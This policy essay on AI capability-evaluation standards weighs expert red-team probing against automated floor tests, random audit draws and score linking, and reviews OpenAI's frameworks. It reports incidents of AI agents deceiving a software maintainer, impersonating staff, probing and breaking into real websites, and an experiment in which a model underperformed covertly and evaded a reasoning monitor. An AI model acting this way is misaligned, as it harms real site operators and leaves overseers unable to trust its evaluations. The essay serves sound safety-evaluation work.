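When a developer publishes a result, readers need to know how hard the testers tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, contains 28 criteria, three of which concern elicitation. Under these three, a report should name the exact model version tested, state which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted their elicitation, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail.

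Reviewers give each criterion one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it partly does and none if it doesn't. For example, a report might name the model version, mention the safeguards without saying which were active, and say only that testers "tried several prompts". It might get 1, 0.5 and 0, which is half the points available for elicitation.

Many published reports fall short of the standard, according to its developers, because they leave out basic details of method. Some give results only for the model with its safeguards on, which understates how dangerous it would be after someone removed them. Others leave readers unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation. OpenAI's report on o3 used a public set of questions about laboratory procedures that the company had converted from multiple choice to open-ended. The change may have improved the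 test, but outsiders cannot interpret the result unless the report documents the change well.

Five people scored two recent reports with a near-final version of the criteria to see whether they would reach similar conclusions, and the developers then clarified the wording. Scorers can therefore apply the criteria to real reports, but a high total would be weak evidence of good elicitation. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so 23 apply to a test that a language model grades and that has a human comparison group. If a reviewer adds up the points, a report that omits elicitation entirely could still get 20 out of 23, or 87%. A regulator should look at the three elicitation criteria separately.

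The standard assesses only the reporting, so a badly run test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly. It also doesn't cover red teaming, so it would need adapting for expert probing. Some of its criteria would carry over well, such as those requiring reports to disclose how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about what they mean. An expert team should also state how much time it spent on each approach.

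Such a record can be very long when agents work for days. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. This is useful for reviewers too, because a summary of a long transcript can easily be wrong.

### Checking a finding and checking a failure

Suppose that in their second week, experts build a scaffold that lets a model take over a simulated company's network. They can give a second team the scaffold, the model version, the starting state of the network and the full log. Once a replay confirms that the attack route works, the second team can measure how often the model finds it. If the experts reported success in one attempt out of four, the second team needs 11 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. It can also remove the experts' hints one at a time to see how much of the attack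 the model can do alone.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a success of this kind as conclusive evidence that the model has the ability. They also point out that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

Some findings can't be checked by repeating the test. Nobody should try again to deceive a real software maintainer in order to check AISI's July results, so verification has to rest on the logs and on other people's records. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed to AISI that the agents had broken its terms of service, and AISI planned an independent review by METR. In biology, specialists usually have to judge whether a model's advice would work without carrying it out.

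If the experts report no successes, a second team has none to replay, and repeating the failed attempts provides only limited information. After 30 independent failures with one method, testers can be about 95% confident that the method works less than 10% of the time. A method that works 5% of the time might still be useful to an attacker, because it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Failures with one method, however many, also don't show how well an untried method would work.

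A reviewer can instead compare the search with what the reference attacker could do. The developer should claim only what the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can use the records to verify that three specialists with AL2 access could not make the model complete the attack in 20 days, but not that the model cannot complete the attack.

### Practical difficulties

Qualified people are scarce. The code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If each risk took three specialists 20 days, one model would require 240 days of specialist work. A developer that released six such models a year would need between six and seven full-time specialists, and ten such developers would need about 65, divided among quite different fields. The code's exemption for models similar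 to earlier ones would reduce these numbers, as would using only automated tests for minor updates.

Testing also burdens developers, whose staff have to set up secure access and answer questions, and a long test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can appoint one person to coordinate the test, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments. They add that emerging standards for AI evaluations can shorten negotiations over terms. A harder problem is that the developer may keep changing the model during the 20 days, so the released version may differ from the one the experts examined. Replaying the most serious findings on the final version would help, though a change could create new abilities that the replay would miss.

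Evaluators need access to probe a closed model, and the developer does not always decide whether they get it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that the White House asked both companies in September not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A US official told *Politico* that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off, so the request did not end its access to American models. But a standard that requires 20 days of outside probing before release would be hard to meet if a government can decide when the probing begins.

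The code gives evaluators somewhat more protection once a model is on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless it qualifies as similar to a safe one. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable, but they begin after the release decision, which is too late for an open-weight model.

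Some findings are too dangerous to publish in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer omit hazardous information without losing points if it gives the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the public report includes a statement from that body. Readers then must trust one outside organisation instead of the developer alone. This works well for a confirmed success, which the outside body can replay, but after a failed search the body's statement can cover only what the experts tried.

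Results also vary with the team, which is a reason to use more than one and adds to the cost.

### Tests on the live internet

Risk also limited realistic tests of hacking ability in 2026. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and had resumed most of its testing by October 1.

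Other organisations had similar problems. According to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, and that it was reviewing how agents used the internet in training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had compromised the sites. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

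Outside evaluators were also involved. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed the organisation's site and impersonated its staff during a test involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outside evaluators' requests for internet access, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*.

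The restrictions make it less reassuring when experts find no dangerous capability, because they have tested an attacker with fewer resources than the real one. They don't weaken the evidence when experts do find one, since a model that breaks into a simulated network without the internet could presumably do so with it. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and expert probing would reveal the danger 60% of the time with internet access but only 40% of the time without it. If the experts find nothing, the chance falls to about 29% with internet access but only to about 38% without it.

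How much a restricted test misses depends on the attack. Testers can supply many of the tools and documents that a model would otherwise look up, so the test may miss little when an attack relies on those. An attack that depends on deceiving people is much harder to reproduce in a closed environment, and the July incident suggests that some models will attempt such attacks. Testers could estimate how much the test misses by taking models they have already tested with internet access and retesting them under the new restrictions. The estimate might be too low for newer models, which may make better use of the internet.

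A less realistic environment may also change how a model behaves. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. If a closed network looks more obviously like a test, a model that would hold back during tests is more likely to recognise one. If the model then failed, experts could not easily tell whether the cause was the missing internet access or the model holding back.

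Under the code, developers can support a claim that a test reflects the real world by documenting how the test differs from it. A report on probing without internet access should therefore state that restriction beside the result. It should also either limit the worst-case claim to attackers who work offline or use a wider safety margin to cover attackers who work online.

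## How a standard with two parts would work, and where it could fail

A standard could require both a floor test and expert probing, and fix in advance how the results lead to a decision. It would work in five steps:

1. Every covered model takes the floor test, in the version with the fewest safeguards.
2. If any of several stated triggers applies, specialists probe the model for a set number of days.
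3. A second team replays any dangerous success that the specialists report.
4. The regulator applies a decision rule to both results.
5. On a set schedule, the body that maintains the standard turns confirmed findings into new floor-test tasks.

The decision rule has to cover every combination of results:

| Floor test | Experts confirm a danger | Experts find no danger | No probing |
|---|---|---|---|
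| Trips | Stronger safeguards | Temporary safeguards stay until the experts explain why the ability is not dangerous | Not allowed |
| Stays below | Stronger safeguards | Release with a safety margin | Release with a safety margin; probing may follow later |

Under this rule, a confirmed finding outweighs a low floor score. Suppose a model scores 12% on a floor test with an alarm level of 40%. Experts then build a scaffold that lets the model take over a well-defended network, and a second team replays the attack. The 12% is still correct for the original scaffold, but it is no longer a reason to think the model can't carry out the attack.

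A failed search does not cancel a high floor score in the same way, because the model has already done the test tasks. The experts can dispute only whether the ability to do those tasks is dangerous.

### When probing starts

Some triggers follow from the floor test or from events:

- The model trips the floor test.
- Its score is still rising steeply at the token limit.
- The developer plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model further.
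- Someone publishes an elicitation method that greatly improves results on similar models.
- The model does something that its scores gave no reason to expect.

All of these depend on a visible sign of danger, and a model that the floor test badly underestimates may show none. Its score is low, and may have levelled off early because the scaffold limits what the model can do. If experts probed only the models that showed visible signs, they would rarely examine the ones that the floor test gets wrong, and nobody would learn how often the test is wrong.

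A model that underperforms on purpose may also show no sign of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told two models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had failed deliberately. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model underperforming covertly. The model was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would underperform on its own initiative.

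With a random trigger, the regulator could send the experts a random one in ten of the models that stay below the alarm level, whether or not they show any warning sign. Suppose 50 models a year stay below that level, 4.5% of them are dangerous, and probing a dangerous model reveals the danger 60% of the time. The regulator would then draw five models a year and have about a 13% chance of uncovering at least one dangerous model in a year, or about a 50% chance over five years.

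The draws are a slow way to find dangerous models, but they give the regulator its only direct estimate of how many dangerous models the floor test misses. They also make it riskier for a developer to elicit a model poorly. If a developer releases six models a year, all below the alarm level, the regulator has a 47% chance of drawing at least one of them.

The regulator can draw some models more often than others without biasing the estimate. It might draw half of the models that score just below the alarm level and a tenth of the rest. Each dangerous model found in the first group then counts as two, and each one found in the second group counts as ten. If the experts found one in each group, the regulator would estimate that the floor test had missed about 12 dangerous models, not counting any that the experts also missed.

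A periodic trigger for testing covers models that a release trigger would miss. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than single models, and to be repeated at intervals regardless of releases. Periodic testing also takes account of improved methods, since a model that experts examined in March may be easier to exploit in September.

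### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had a voluntary policy with a similar structure since April 2025. Under section 3 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. "Deep dives", which can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations, then provide evidence on whether the automated results are right. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often.

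The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, ask for a deep dive, or, if the scores are low enough, recommend "no further action". The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice.

The framework's introduction mentions periodic deep dives, but section 3 sets no interval for them and assigns none at random. Instead, the advisory group asks for a deep dive when it thinks it needs more evidence. If the automated tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the group will see low scores and have less reason to ask for one.

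OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 and explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. Both documents treat a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The newer one also lists expert red teaming and outside evaluations among the evidence OpenAI uses to check its automated tests. It adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The temporary safeguards in the decision rule above have the same purpose as this practice.

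In its 2026 framework, OpenAI also says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a high score on them does not prove that it has. This is hard to reconcile with the lower bound. Easy tasks that are necessary steps toward an attack can work this way, but only if the elicitation was good enough for them. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" for such uncertainty but does not give their size.

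Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to another. The first exception could be a problem unless OpenAI takes "capabilities" to include whatever the latest methods can elicit.

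Under the 2026 framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but doesn't have to. The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, requires independent evaluators unless an exemption applies. In the EU, therefore, the law supports the second part of the design more than OpenAI's own policy does.

### What deep dives added for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows both parts in use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

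After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold, the first model to do so. The company had delayed parts of its development and release, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

The automated tests alone could hardly have supported that conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. That score would reach any alarm level set for the test. But the flaws were already public and the target was not a complete browser, while the threshold concerns unknown flaws in real products.

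OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

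These experts chose the targets, supervised the work and checked the results. OpenAI did not let them give the model ideas or steer its research, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help. Astra used OpenAI's standard scaffold. The exercise was therefore narrower than the expert probing a worst-case standard would require, in which specialists would also try to build a better scaffold.

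The deep dives clearly contributed to the Critical rating. It is harder to say how much they changed what OpenAI did, because the company began strengthening its safeguards on August 7, when it still thought only that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this was partly a response to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

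In hacking, the experts' findings agreed with the automated scores. A low automated score would have tested the design harder. All four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological ability gave results below their thresholds, and the non-profit SecureBio also examined the model, partly by hand. But for the ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the "High" threshold after five automated tests, and the system card describes no expert-led assessment.

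According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident, because it had underestimated what the model could do (reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin, 2026). The report does not attribute the underestimate to any particular test. But when a company matches its safeguards to its estimate of a model's ability, a low estimate leaves the model under weak safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

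### Changing the floor test without losing the trend

A floor test needs new tasks as models improve, and confirmed findings are a good source of them. Suppose experts discover that a model can break into a certain kind of database. The maintainers can build a similar database, give it a fixed starting state, write an automatic scoring rule and remove the experts' hints. They should also change the details, because the developer has seen the original attack and could train its next model to fail on it.

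New tasks make the test harder, so laboratories have to run both versions on the same models to connect the scores. In this example, the scores are invented:

| Model | Old version | New version | Odds, old | Odds, new | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| B | 70% | 35% | 2.33 | 0.54 | 4.3 |
| C | 85% | 60% | 5.67 | 1.50 | 3.8 |

The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. A model's odds on the old version are about four times its odds on the new one, which gives a rule for converting scores:

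odds on the old version ≈ 4 × odds on the new version

Odds work better here than percentages because the gap in percentage points varies (30 for model A and 25 for model C) and adding a fixed number of points could push a score above 100%.

Suppose model D then scores 80% on the new version. Its odds are 4, which converts to 16 on the old version, or a score of about 94%. Model C scored 85% on the old version, so the trend is still rising, even though the unconverted scores suggest a decline.

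The regulator also needs to convert the alarm level. A level of 40% on the old version has odds of 0.67, which become 0.17 on the new version, or about 14%. If the regulator left the level at 40%, the rule would be much weaker, because a model would need the equivalent of 73% on the old version to trigger the alarm.

Three models are too few for a reliable link. With 100 tasks in each version and independent errors, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 2.8 to 5.8, so the converted alarm level could be anywhere from 10% to 19%. A cautious regulator would choose the lower end. The error also builds up with each revision, roughly doubling after four. Keeping some old tasks in each new version helps because testers can then check the trend directly.

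The models that connect the two versions must score well away from 0% and 100% on both. GPT-6 Astra could not have linked ExploitBench to a harder version, because its perfect score doesn't show how far its ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had benefited from seeing old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on it for comparison. Maintainers should build a replacement and run the comparison before the best models reach the maximum, while they still have models with middling scores on both versions.

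If maintainers add tasks to a new version because a particular model could do them, they should not use that model's scores on those tasks to link the new version to the old one. Those scores would make the new version look easier than it is for other models.

Changes in scoring are simpler to handle. OpenAI slightly changed how it scored ExploitBench between two system cards, which raised scores overall. If a laboratory has kept its logs, it can rescore old runs under the new rule without testing the models again.

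Scores can't be converted between the two versions if they measure different abilities. OpenAI is replacing two biology tests and reported them one last time alongside their successors. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both old tests, with 0% against 7.6% on one and 11.3% against 13.7% on the other. It did better on two of the new tests, scoring 0.40 against 0.30 and 0.45 against 0.43. Because the ranking reverses, no rule that preserves the order of models can convert scores on the old tests into scores on these new ones. In such a case, the maintainers should start a new trend line and say so.

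### What separation achieves

Separating the two parts lets the regulator judge each by a suitable criterion. A floor test is good if competent laboratories get the same score. Expert probing is good if the team matched the reference attacker's effort and other people can replay what it found. A single criterion would either discourage experts from trying unusual ideas, by requiring two teams to get the same result, or make floor test scores useless for comparison, by letting laboratories run the test in their own way.

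A two-part standard also changes what a developer can claim. If a fixed test is used alone, a company whose model scores 12% can easily present the result as evidence of safety. Under a two-part standard, the same score determines only whether the floor test itself triggers expert testing. After America's Common Criteria scheme moved to prescribed tests, laboratories had less reason to look beyond them, and a separate duty to probe restores that reason.

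The regulator gains a minimum requirement it can enforce without much argument. An official can check within a day whether a company ran 71 tasks with the right token budget, whereas a dispute over whether its elicitation was "state of the art" could last for months.

### Where the design could fail

Expert probing is hard to enforce because it has no pass mark. If a team reports that it found nothing, a regulator can't easily tell whether the search was thorough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, makes a related complaint that the level of assurance required for safeguards against misuse is very unclear. Regulators can instead enforce the conditions of the work, as financial authorities do when they certify test attacks on banks. They can check the team's days, budget, access and records, and penalise a developer that refuses any of these. They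 can also test the team on a model with a known hidden ability. This would expose incompetent teams, but a competent team that wants to please its client could still do well on the practice model and make little effort on the real one. The regulator should therefore choose the team, at least for random draws.

Cost is probably a greater threat. A floor test for hacking costs a few thousand dollars, while probing each risk takes three specialists 20 working days. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to keep the floor test and neglect the probing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's experts did carry out long tests of Astra that summer, but these deep dives depended on the company's willingness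 to pay for them.

A legal duty can deal with much of this problem if the triggers are binding and developers with a low floor score are not excused from anything else. Developers could pay into a common fund for the random draws, so that no company saves money by avoiding them. If money is still short, the regulator should probe fewer models rather than shorten each search. In the earlier example, a five-day search finds a danger about 4% of the time and a 20-day search does so 29% of the time. Four five-day searches of equally dangerous models would therefore find 0.16 dangers on average, while one 20-day search would find 0.29.

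Results from the two parts may also seem to contradict each other, as they did for Astra. OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and found serious new flaws in real products, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and none of the seven hardest.

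These results can all be true. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without the public internet, and the targets may not have had the same protections. Under the decision rule, if someone else can replay OpenAI's successes, they count despite Irregular's failures. But the rule can't determine what counts as "fully hardened". The standard would have to define such terms before testing starts and name someone to resolve disputes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a dispute procedure for outside assessors who work inside the company, although that programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than dangerous capabilities.

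A developer could also explain away an unwelcome result. Under both of OpenAI's frameworks, company staff make the final decision on a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is a real danger, but a standard can't do without judgement. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. It refused many of the others, and if every refusal counts as a success, the score is 90%. Neither figure is the model's true ability, so someone has to decide which to use, and OpenAI used the higher one. Outside testers face similar choices. When METR (2026) ran a fixed set of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on decisions by METR's staff.

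The standard can instead let a developer raise a model's risk rating on its own authority. To set aside a tripped alarm or a confirmed finding, the developer would need an independent reviewer's agreement and would have to publish its reasons. The reviewer must also be free to disagree in public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. It is reasonable for a company to check for sensitive details, but the power to veto the whole text would also let it block the reviewer's disagreement.

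### The rival proposal: one test with a fixed effort

A simpler standard would drop the floor test and have experts examine every model with the reference attacker's time, money and tools. Nobody could then mistake a score from an automated test for proof of safety, and no model would go unexamined because such a test had underestimated its capabilities. The regulator would also have only one kind of result to interpret.

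The two-part standard already includes this test as its second part, so the disagreement is about how many models should get it. If ten developers each released six models a year, probing every model would take about 65 full-time specialists. If the triggers selected a third of those models, about 22 specialists would be enough. The simpler standard would also not show the trend over time.

The quality of the floor test determines which standard finds more of the dangerous models. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that expert probing reveals a danger 60% of the time. Probing all 1,000 would find 60. In the two-part standard, a floor test that flags 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the others sends 105 models to the experts, and a one-in-ten draw from the unflagged models adds about 90. If the experts never wrongly clear a flagged model, the standard catches 60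 dangerous models through the floor test and two or three through the draw, which is slightly more than probing every model would find, with about a fifth of the expert work.

If the floor test flags only 30% of dangerous models, the two-part standard catches about 34, while the simpler one still catches 60. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the random draws are how to find out. Until there have been enough draws, experts should probe every open-weight release and each developer's most capable model, whatever their floor scores. There are few such models, and a mistake about an open-weight release cannot be undone.
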